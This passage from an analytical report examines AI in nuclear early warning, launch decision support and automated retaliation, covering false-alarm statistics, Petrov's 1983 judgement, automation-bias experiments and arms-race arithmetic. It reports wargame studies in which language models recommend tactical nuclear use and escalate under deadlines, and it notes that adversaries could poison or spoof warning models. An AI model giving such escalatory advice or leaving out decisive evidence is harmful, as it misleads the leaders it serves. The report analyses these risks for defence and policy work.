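chance that an alarm is real = Pd / (Pd + (1 − P)f)

| Illustrative case | Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
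| Starting case | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Fewer false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, same sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Detecting 100% of attacks instead of 99% would leave the probability that an alarm is real at 9%. AI would have to reduce false alarms to make alarms more believable.

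In a crisis, leaders have more reason to believe an alarm even if the sensors are no more accurate. If they think an attack has become 100 times likelier, their estimate of the chance that the same alarm is real rises from 9% to 91%. That estimate is correct if they have judged the crisis correctly, but if the true risk of attack has not changed, the chance is still only 9% and they are about ten times too confident. AI could cause this error even if the sensors worked perfectly, for example if an intelligence program exaggerated an enemy's preparations for war. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, as both sides move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's sensors.

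A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellites. In the starting case, an alarm from both would have a 99.9% chance of being real. If one in a hundred of the satellites' false alarms had a cause that also fooled the radar, that chance would fall to 91%. This is a good reason not to let a single AI model merge the two sets of data before anyone has looked at them separately, because one flaw in the model could corrupt both.

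How sure leaders need to be before firing depends on what they would lose by waiting. If they judge that firing by mistake would be nine times as bad as waiting through a real attack, they should fire only if they are more than 90% sure the attack is real. With the starting system they would never fire in peacetime, because an alarm is only 9% likely to be real. With 100 times fewer false alarms, they would fire after every alarm, and about one launch in 11 would be a mistake. So better warning could make an accidental war more likely if leaders acted on alarms they would previously have doubted. A state with secure submarines loses much less by waiting. If its leaders considered a mistaken launch 1,000 times worse than waiting, they would need to be 99.9% sure, and they wouldn't fire on an alarm from either system. Real leaders won't calculate like this, but those who believe they will lose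 everything by waiting will probably accept weaker evidence.

### Petrov's judgement in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Oko, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, although he had no proof. He later explained that he didn't expect an American attack to start with only five missiles, that he had doubts about the system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

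Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. This is hard to know, because Petrov's job was to report, and his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation. But his report of a false alarm spared them from deciding within minutes whether to wait, at a time of high tension.

Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was statistically sound. Suppose only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms nearly always show only a few. Seeing so few missiles would then cut the chance of a real attack in the crisis example from 91% to about 17%. Programmers could write such a rule into warning software, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

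Horowitz sees two ways AI could remove this kind of protection. A state that trusted its software completely might employ fewer watch officers or none, and an officer who remained might defer to the machine. The second seems more likely, and better technology could make it worse. Petrov had reason to doubt Oko because it was new, but an officer whose system had been right for 20 years would find it much harder to say it was wrong.

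### Training data and deception

Horowitz argues that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. The lack of real data is a bigger problem for recognising an attack than for recognising a missile. Hruby and Miller point out that real data exist on ballistic missile launches, though developers may need simulations for newer or rarely tested missiles. But there are few examples of warning systems failing, and nobody has recorded hundreds of missiles rising at once while an enemy jams the sensors. In such unfamiliar conditions, a model may fail abruptly, without a gradual decline to alert its operators.

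The same scarcity makes it impossible to confirm a low false-alarm rate from experience. If each day counts as one check, the starting system would give a false alarm about every 27 years and the improved one about every 2,700. By the arithmetic used earlier for disarming strikes, confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million checks without a false alarm. A simulation could provide that many checks, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

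An enemy could also cause errors on purpose. It could poison the training data, so that the model learns something false, or spoof the finished system with misleading signals. Hruby and Miller suggest that an attacker might hide a launch this way, or that a third party might fake an attack as a diversion. A fake attack would be most dangerous against a state that launches on warning, because a state that rides out an attack before retaliating would learn that it was fake when no warheads exploded.

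### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Having a person check the software helps only if that person is willing to disagree with it. Horowitz cites a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Skitka also describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that told them when to act. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid could make mistakes.

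On six occasions the gauges showed that action was needed but the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time, even though they thought the aid was right only slightly more than 80% of the time. The true figure was 94%. But the aid raised their overall score from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. A military could therefore adopt warning software because it improves average performance, and find that its officers do worse in the rare case that matters most, when the software is wrong.

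Experienced pilots made similar mistakes in simulator trials described in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

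In a more recent study from medicine, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. They missed 49% of dangerous prescriptions without software, 8% when the software alerted them correctly, and 78% when it failed to flag the danger. False alerts also led them to withhold a safe drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% when they had no software. The researchers had told them to double-check the alerts and given them a reference to use.

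*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists were in a similar position to a warning officer who has learned to rely on a system before it fails, although a real system would fail much less often.

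The military experiments found less blind acceptance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The people least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 29% for people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22% for the most familiar. On a broader index that also included knowledge and experience of AI, the chance rose from 20% to 25% and then fell to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include cases where the AI was right, so they measure reliance on AI rather than how often it misled people.

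*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education used AI advice on the same task. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In a statistical model of only those trials where the advice was wrong, the figures were about 8% and 18%. Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Rejecting correct advice would be serious for a state that has to fire before an attack lands, but much less so for one that can wait for the first explosion.

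People followed wrong advice far more often in the flight and prescribing experiments than in the aircraft identification ones. The tasks were different, but one likely reason is that Kahn and colleagues' participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Warning officers usually see an alert before they judge the data, because the alert prompts them to look. A warning centre could have one officer assess the sensor data without seeing the software's conclusion. This would use up some of the time the software saved, but a state that can ride out an attack can easily spare it.

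### Time to think, and learning when to trust

Horowitz also presents the case for using AI in early warning. Faster missiles have reduced the time between launch and impact, and faster recognition could give leaders some of that time back. They could then think carefully instead of reacting on instinct, and might be less likely to order a hasty strike because of a false warning. People also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or poorly trained. Horowitz doubts that armed forces would fully automate early warning, because they want systems that work and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons.

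*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, concludes that AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. The effect depends largely on how a state uses the minutes AI saves. It could give its leaders longer to decide or wait for radar confirmation. It could also launch sooner so that more of its missiles escape destruction, but then its leaders would gain no time. A rival might cancel any gain by moving its missiles closer.

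Horowitz proposes that trust in a new technology passes through three stages, which would explain why AI might be dangerous at one time and helpful at another. At first people overtrust the technology because they expect more than it can do. His example is from 2003, when American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified. A "trust gap" follows, when the technology has improved but people still remember its failures. In the American Civil War, Union generals kept their soldiers on familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better repeating rifles were available. In the last stage, calibration, people's trust matches how well the technology works.

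Horowitz thinks overtrust is the greatest threat to strategic stability, but undertrust is also a risk, because officers might ignore software that could show that a warning is false. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it. For missile warning, though, Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust might be a useful hedge against too much.

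The three stages are a simplified model, and Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the early hype and that accidents can set adoption back. Calibration seems particularly hard to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a tool by using it often and seeing when it is wrong, but an officer might serve a whole career without a serious false alarm, and a major software update could make past experience a poor guide. Exercises in which the software sometimes gives wrong answers without notice could provide some of the missing practice. Horowitz recommends teaching operators the limits of the specific algorithms they use.

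### American plans in 2026

According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, announced plans in 2026 for AI that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources. The system is meant to identify threats and find connections that human analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that is aimed more directly at false alarms. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile.

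The two projects carry different risks. Software that rejects false missile tracks has a narrow task, and engineers can test much of it against recorded launches. Software that combines sensor data with intelligence could be more useful in a crisis, but the same mistaken intelligence could raise both the estimated risk of attack and the apparent reliability of an alarm. Displaying the sensor data and the intelligence separately would let officers see which was causing the concern.

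Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, although some work continued on protecting NC3 from cyberattack. This lower priority gives the United States time to see how officers use similar software in conventional air and missile defence, where alarms are more common and a mistake is less likely to start a nuclear war.

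## Using AI in attack planning and launch decisions

When leaders decide to use nuclear weapons, they choose among strikes that planners have already prepared. A state that relies on minimum deterrence needs only a short list of cities and industrial sites. These don't move, so a few officers could check the list by hand once a year. A counterforce list is long and soon goes out of date. The first unified US war plan had about a thousand targets, even before the Soviet Union had mobile intercontinental missiles.

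Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers and each one moves twice a day. Planners must then update target locations 200 times a day, and any update may affect which weapon should go to which target. Limited options add more work. If planners divide the targets into ten groups, and a leader may want to strike or spare each group, there are 1,024 combinations. With 20 groups there are more than a million. Planners would not prepare all of them, so a leader in a limited war might want an option that isn't ready.

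Matching weapons to targets is an optimisation problem, and conventional software can do much of the work by searching for the arrangement that best meets a stated goal. Machine learning could help update the target list as new intelligence arrives, and a language model could turn a commander's request into a draft plan. But better planning can't make up for not knowing where launchers are.

### What decision-support systems do

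A descriptive system shows what is happening, for example by putting satellite images and radar tracks on one map. A predictive system estimates what will happen next, such as where a launcher will be in half an hour or how an enemy will respond to a limited strike. A prescriptive system recommends what to do. Luba Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2025) describes Russia's interest in all three. Its military planners want AI to combine satellite images, sensor data and public sources, to model how a crisis might develop, and to generate options for senior leaders.

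A state planning simple retaliation mainly needs a description of which weapons and communication links have survived. A state trying to limit damage also needs predictions, and the shortage of time makes a ready-made recommendation tempting. Officers can check a description against other evidence and eventually compare a prediction with what happened. A recommendation is harder to check because it depends on how much a leader values destroying a missile, sparing a city or gaining an extra hour for diplomacy.

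*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Herbert Lin, 2025) proposes weighing the drawbacks and benefits of each use of AI separately. Lin considers it uncontroversial to have auto-complete in a staff officer's word processor and absurd to hand the launch decision to a computer. For uses in between, he lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The conditions in this table are Lin's, and the answers are judgements based partly on his examples.

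| Condition | Predicting which parts will fail | Preparing a retaliation plan in peacetime | Revising a counterforce plan during a war | Advising whether to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Partly, in logistics | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes, months | Minutes or hours | Only if the force can ride out an attack |
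| There is a clear right answer to test against | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not at the required speed | Yes, if staff keep their own skills |
| Something else can limit the worst failure | Yes | Yes, until someone uses the plan | Hardly | No |

Lin says these conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should look at how many of them a use meets. But counting could mislead them. For example, software that advises on whether to launch might be easy to switch off and leave days for review, but a mistaken launch would still be irreversible. The conditions are more useful for comparing similar tasks. Lin considers AI safer for choosing targets in advance than for choosing them in real time, and better at optimisation than at recommending courses of action. Counterforce against mobile launchers depends on choosing targets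 in real time, so it creates the most demand for AI in tasks that look least safe under Lin's conditions.

Lin also argues that judging these risks requires considering a state's posture. A state that got rid of its vulnerable silo-based missiles would no longer need to launch them on warning, so a mistaken indication of attack would be less dangerous whether or not AI produced it. Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. Lin's example is software that continuously screens the people who work with nuclear weapons and flags signs of financial trouble or drug misuse for a person to review.

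### Language models in simulated crises

A large language model could help write the options that a leader sees, so researchers have tested what such models recommend in invented crises. The best-known early test, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, used models now long out of date. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as national decision-makers while another model generated the consequences of their actions. All five showed some initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally produced violent or nuclear actions.

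Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

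Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for limited or battlefield attacks, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

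Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. This is worrying for a state that plans to launch on warning, because an incoming attack creates a deadline of minutes. But Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The game also had winners and losers, and the briefings gave some leaders risk-taking personalities. No people played it for comparison.

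*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a much larger scale. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the danger. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios, the model faced a crisis and had to choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

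In these crises, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. The share of answers that included either a threat or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. They had no expert answers to compare with the models' choices.

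The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, although the wording differed only in the order of the options. On 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who consulted such a model once might therefore present a nuclear threat to a leader as an option when a second run would have left it out. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these crises, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

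A smaller study from the same month produced very different numbers. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear-armed country against a non-nuclear rival that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was certain to win without using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max still launched in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

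Language also affected launch rates, at least for models that sometimes chose not to launch in English. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a further test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%. Touchent suggests, as an explanation, that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims, but can't confirm this without seeing the models' training data.

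GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in both studies. They launched in 53 to 100% of Touchent's English runs, depending on the model and scenario, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' crises. The most likely explanation is the design of the tests. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game, told the models that their leaders expected to win, removed any risk of retaliation, and deliberately left civilians and ethics out of the prompt. So it makes little sense to call a model aggressive or cautious in general. A planning staff that asked only how to win could get different advice from one that also asked about casualties and retaliation.

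Few studies compare models' choices with people's. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of American university students in four simulations, none of them about nuclear war. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and only 16 to 33% in the second. The models' explanations emphasised cooperation and stability, but all six chose more severe actions in the second round, so a reassuring explanation is poor evidence that the recommended action is restrained. The students escalated as well, though they are a weak substitute for experienced officials.

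None of these experiments shows how a president would use a model's advice. Developers have since released newer models, and a military would add its own instructions, documents and tools. But the experiments do show that a military can't test a model with a few questions and assume it will behave the same way in a real crisis.

### When rivals mean different things by deterrence

AI software that predicts what a rival will do needs some account of how that rival thinks. Zatsepina argues that advice from such software could cause escalation even if nothing malfunctions. In Western usage, deterrence usually means threatening a response so that an enemy won't act. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and includes active steps to limit an opponent using nuclear forces, conventional weapons and information campaigns. Russian policy also deliberately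 keeps opponents unsure about when and how Russia would retaliate.

Suppose Russia sends its launchers out of their garrisons during a crisis to make NATO back off. A Western AI system that treats dispersal as preparation for an attack might report that the chance of a first strike had risen sharply. NATO might then raise its own alert level, and a Russian system might report that NATO was preparing to attack, with both systems working as designed.

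Zatsepina also discusses "reflexive control", a Russian idea of shaping what opponents see so that their own reasoning leads them to the choice Russia wants. It requires a good understanding of how the opponent processes information. If a government relied on one AI system to interpret a crisis, an adversary that learned how the system weighed evidence would know which evidence to fake.

Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. She points out that human analysts also misread Russia, often by assuming that Russians think as they do. It is unclear whether AI would make this worse. Jensen and colleagues offer a little evidence that models can take account of different doctrines. In a follow-up check, 25% of the answers advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But a model that relies on a state's declared policy could be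 wrong if the state's war plans or posture differ from that policy. Planners could at least ask for separate assessments based on different assumptions about the rival, and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

### Perimeter

A decision-support system still leaves a person to give the order. The Soviet Union automated more of the process with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which it built during the Cold War to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it reportedly worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Other accounts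 add that this official could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

By this description, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the last decision to a person. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet officials. Some described a fully automatic version, while others said that Soviet leaders considered one and rejected it. Accounts also differ over how much Perimeter relied on its sensors and whether it ran all the time or only in a crisis. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it was still on duty, but outsiders don't know what it can do today.

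There is also disagreement about whether Perimeter made war more or less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, argued that it reduced the pressure to launch hastily. Leaders who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if they died. Because Perimeter responded only to actual explosions, a false alarm from a satellite would not have set it off. But a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might have looked like a successful attack, and the decision to launch would then have been up to the official in the bunker.

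### The case for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) made the best-known argument for a similar American system. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States had designed much of its command system when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside the Soviet Union, which left time to react. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles were shortening that time, so the president might not be able to make a considered decision and send an order before the attack landed. They concluded that the country might need an automated response system based on AI, an idea they admitted "might seem unfathomable".

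The argument for automatic retaliation is strongest for a state that fears decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off its leaders. Suppose an attack would have a 30% chance of preventing anyone from ordering retaliation. The state would then have a 30% chance of not retaliating, however many of its weapons survived, and those odds might tempt an enemy to attack. An automatic system that always worked would remove that chance. But if it also had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the risk of an accidental nuclear war would be about 0.5% over 50 years.

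Suppose instead that the state has submarines at sea, several communication links and clear rules about who takes over if the president dies, so that the chance that no launch order is given is only 1%. Automation could reduce that chance by at most one percentage point, but would bring the same risk of accident as before. These figures are illustrative, but they show why automation appeals less to a state that trusts its forces and command system to survive. Such a state can also prepare for decapitation by giving other people authority to launch, as US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances, although an officer with that authority might launch without good reason.

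Lowther and McGiffin's proposal also differs from Perimeter as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it. Perimeter reportedly waited for explosions, whereas a system meant to respond before an attack lands would have to act on warnings. It would be exposed to false alarms, and no one would have the chance to question them. O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Submarines and better-protected command posts would ease the problem of short warning without automating the launch.

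### Automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state could also automate its weapons to intimidate an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war over someone else's territory is hard to believe, because the state making it would probably suffer retaliation. The prospect of retaliation doesn't affect a computer's decision unless its programmers make it a factor. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might therefore make the threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

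They tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read that President Putin had explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version humans in Russia would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the human-controlled one.

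| Measure | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament (MPs), 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross Russia's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 11% | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
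| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The 2023 wording stressed that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this emphasis from the later studies to make the test harder. Surprisingly, the MPs were less willing to cross the line in the machine version, even though they thought a nuclear attack was about equally likely in both versions, at roughly 39%. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters.

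Making the threat explicit mattered at least as much as automating it. In the first study, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. A state that won a confrontation by making explicit threats could therefore face a better-armed opponent in the next one.

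These experiments can't show how a prime minister would act in a real crisis. Most MPs have never had to make such a decision, and they answered a questionnaire without intelligence briefings, allied pressure or the fear of being responsible for a war. The experiments also studied only the people receiving the threat, so they provide no evidence about whether a Russian leader would be willing to give up control.

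The scenario also made the threat unusually easy to believe, because in it British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept that real proof would be very hard to provide. A state wouldn't share its computer code, and it would have good reason to bluff. A leader could also keep a secret off switch, which would make the system safer but the commitment false. They still argue that even a partly believed claim might make an opponent more cautious, but they describe the effects as modest and recommend against building such systems. To reduce the temptation to build them, they suggest that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike capability.

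### Pledges of human control

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stressed the need for humans, instead of AI, to have control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

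The Biden–Xi statement mentions only the decision itself, while the 2022 text also covers actions that inform a decision, which could include assessing a warning or drawing up options. But the 2022 text applies only to "critical" actions and doesn't say which ones those are. "Involvement" could mean anything from making an independent assessment to signing off. Lin finds it unclear whether promises to keep people "in the loop" extend to evaluating early-warning data or recommending targets.

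According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had said in some form by August 2026 that people would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements are not a treaty. That month, Schwartz and Horowitz described the understanding between the United States and China as still informal, and proposed a legally binding ban on automated launch that more nuclear-armed states could join. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for international agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

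A state could keep its pledge and still let AI largely determine what its leader decides. Lin imagines a case in which no people work between the sensors and the president. Software processes the sensor data, concludes that an attack is under way and gives the president a confident recommendation. The president makes the final choice, so a human is technically in the loop. But the president has no other information to judge by, and automation bias makes him or her less likely to disagree with the software.

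Less complete automation could have a similar effect. Suppose software reduces 1,000 intelligence reports to ten for a leader to read, and leaves out the only three that suggest an enemy's movements are part of an exercise. The leader would have full control of the decision but might still get it badly wrong. Software could also shape a decision through the options it offers. If all three of the plans it presents involve a nuclear strike, the leader may not realise that they could wait, or ask staff to prepare a conventional response.

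A pledge about nuclear decisions also doesn't cover AI used in conventional war, even though such AI could help cause a nuclear crisis. Lin gives the example of an AI system authorized to use non-nuclear weapons against satellites. If those satellites also supported the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear attack was about to follow.

Verification is another weakness of agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a computer is doing, and Lin argues that even inspectors could not rely on the code a state showed them. He concludes that such agreements would be impossible to verify. Schwartz and Horowitz largely accept this, but think a formal ban would still help because a state would face greater consequences for breaking its word, especially if it had also written the ban into domestic law.

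States can adopt several safeguards on their own, without verification. A military could have some officers judge the evidence independently, as a warning centre could. It could also mark which options and summaries AI produced, keep the original reports available, and always include the option of waiting. But a state that depends on launching vulnerable missiles within minutes may have to choose between making a careful human decision and launching in time.

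## How one state's doctrine changes its rival's choices

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons and its rival starts using AI to look for them. If the chance of destroying each one rises from 90% to 98%, the expected number of survivors falls from ten to two. The chance that none survives goes from almost nothing to 13%. The state may want only minimum deterrence, but its existing force may no longer provide it. It has five main ways to respond:

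| Response | Effect in this example | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more weapons | 500 weapons would restore ten expected survivors | Missiles, warheads, bases and crews for decades | The rival may think the state is preparing a first strike, and build more itself |
| Hide them better | Could bring the chance of loss back to 90% | Decoys, tunnels, submarines, and fuel and repairs for launchers that move more | Hiding may fail without the owner knowing, and sending launchers out in a crisis can look like preparation for war |
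| Launch on warning | Could fire most of the 100 before they are hit | Satellites, radars and missiles that are always ready | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Delegate launch authority | Saves no weapons, but lets officers fire the survivors if leaders are dead or cut off | Little money | An officer might launch by mistake or without good reason |
| Accept the risk | Leaves two expected survivors | Nothing at first | The rival may make bolder threats, or be tempted to strike in a crisis |

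Launching on warning and delegating authority cost much less than building 400 more weapons, but they also endanger the rival. In this example, the rival used AI to cut the expected retaliation from ten weapons to two. If the state now adopts launch on warning, the rival could face nearly 100 weapons, possibly launched because of a faulty sensor. A counterforce programme can therefore leave its owner worse off even if the software works.

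### The price of staying ahead

A state that wants an average of ten weapons to survive an attack needs 10 / (1 − p) weapons, where p is the chance of losing each one. It needs 100 weapons if the attack would destroy 90% of them, 200 if 95%, and 500 if 98%. Each time the attacker halves the share that survives, the defender has to double its arsenal to keep the same number.

Whether the defender can afford this depends on what each improvement costs the attacker. By Fetter and Sankaran's figures, expanding a radar constellation from 21 satellites to 88 would cost about $67 billion. If better software for existing satellites were enough, the attacker might pay far less, say $1 billion. Nobody knows how much either would raise p, so the table assumes each step costs one of these amounts. It shows the most the defender could pay for each extra weapon without spending more than the attacker.

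| Rise in p | Extra weapons needed | Break-even price if the attacker pays $67 billion | Break-even price if the attacker pays $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 100 | $670 million | $10 million |
| 95% to 98% | 300 | $223 million | $3.3 million |
| 98% to 99% | 500 | $134 million | $2 million |

A long-range missile with its warhead and launcher probably costs at least tens of millions of dollars. The defender could therefore keep up with an attacker that had to buy satellites, at least at first, but not with one that only had to improve its software.

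The traditional view is more favourable to the defender. According to *Variable MADness*, Glaser thinks that modest spending on retaliatory forces can offset very large spending on offensive ones, so competition need not be intense. Glaser argues that this held for most of the Cold War because rich countries could build many warheads, hide submarines easily and harden their silos, while missile defences worked too poorly to matter. Accurate missiles have weakened the argument about silos, and cheap tracking software would weaken the argument about warhead numbers.

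But the defender can answer cheap software with decoys instead of expensive missiles. Suppose it has 20 real launchers and 180 decoys that the attacker can't tell from real ones. An attacker with 100 warheads can target half of the 200 objects, with a 90% chance of destroying each one it targets. On average, 11 real launchers survive, compared with 10 if the defender had 100 real launchers and no decoys. If the attacker has 200 warheads, an average of only two survive, so decoys work best against an attacker that is short of weapons.

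Glaser applied similar reasoning to China in a Belfer Center policy brief. He wrote that China could defeat American radar satellites by hiding its launchers, using decoys and attacking the satellites. Attacking the satellites would risk the kind of escalation that Lin describes, and China might have to attack them early in a crisis.

### Acting on what a rival might be able to do

The defender has to choose the size of its arsenal without knowing p. If the true figure is 90% but its planners believe 98%, they will want 500 weapons instead of 100, and an attack would leave 50 instead of 10. The rival sees 500 weapons and may conclude that the defender has given up on minimum deterrence. It then has a reason to improve its own counterforce, which seems to confirm the planners' high estimate.

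AI makes this kind of mistake more likely because outsiders can't see how capable it is. A state has reason to hide its software's strengths so that its rival doesn't develop countermeasures, but it may also exaggerate them to frighten the rival. Even a state that wanted to reassure its rival would struggle to prove that its software was less capable than the rival feared.

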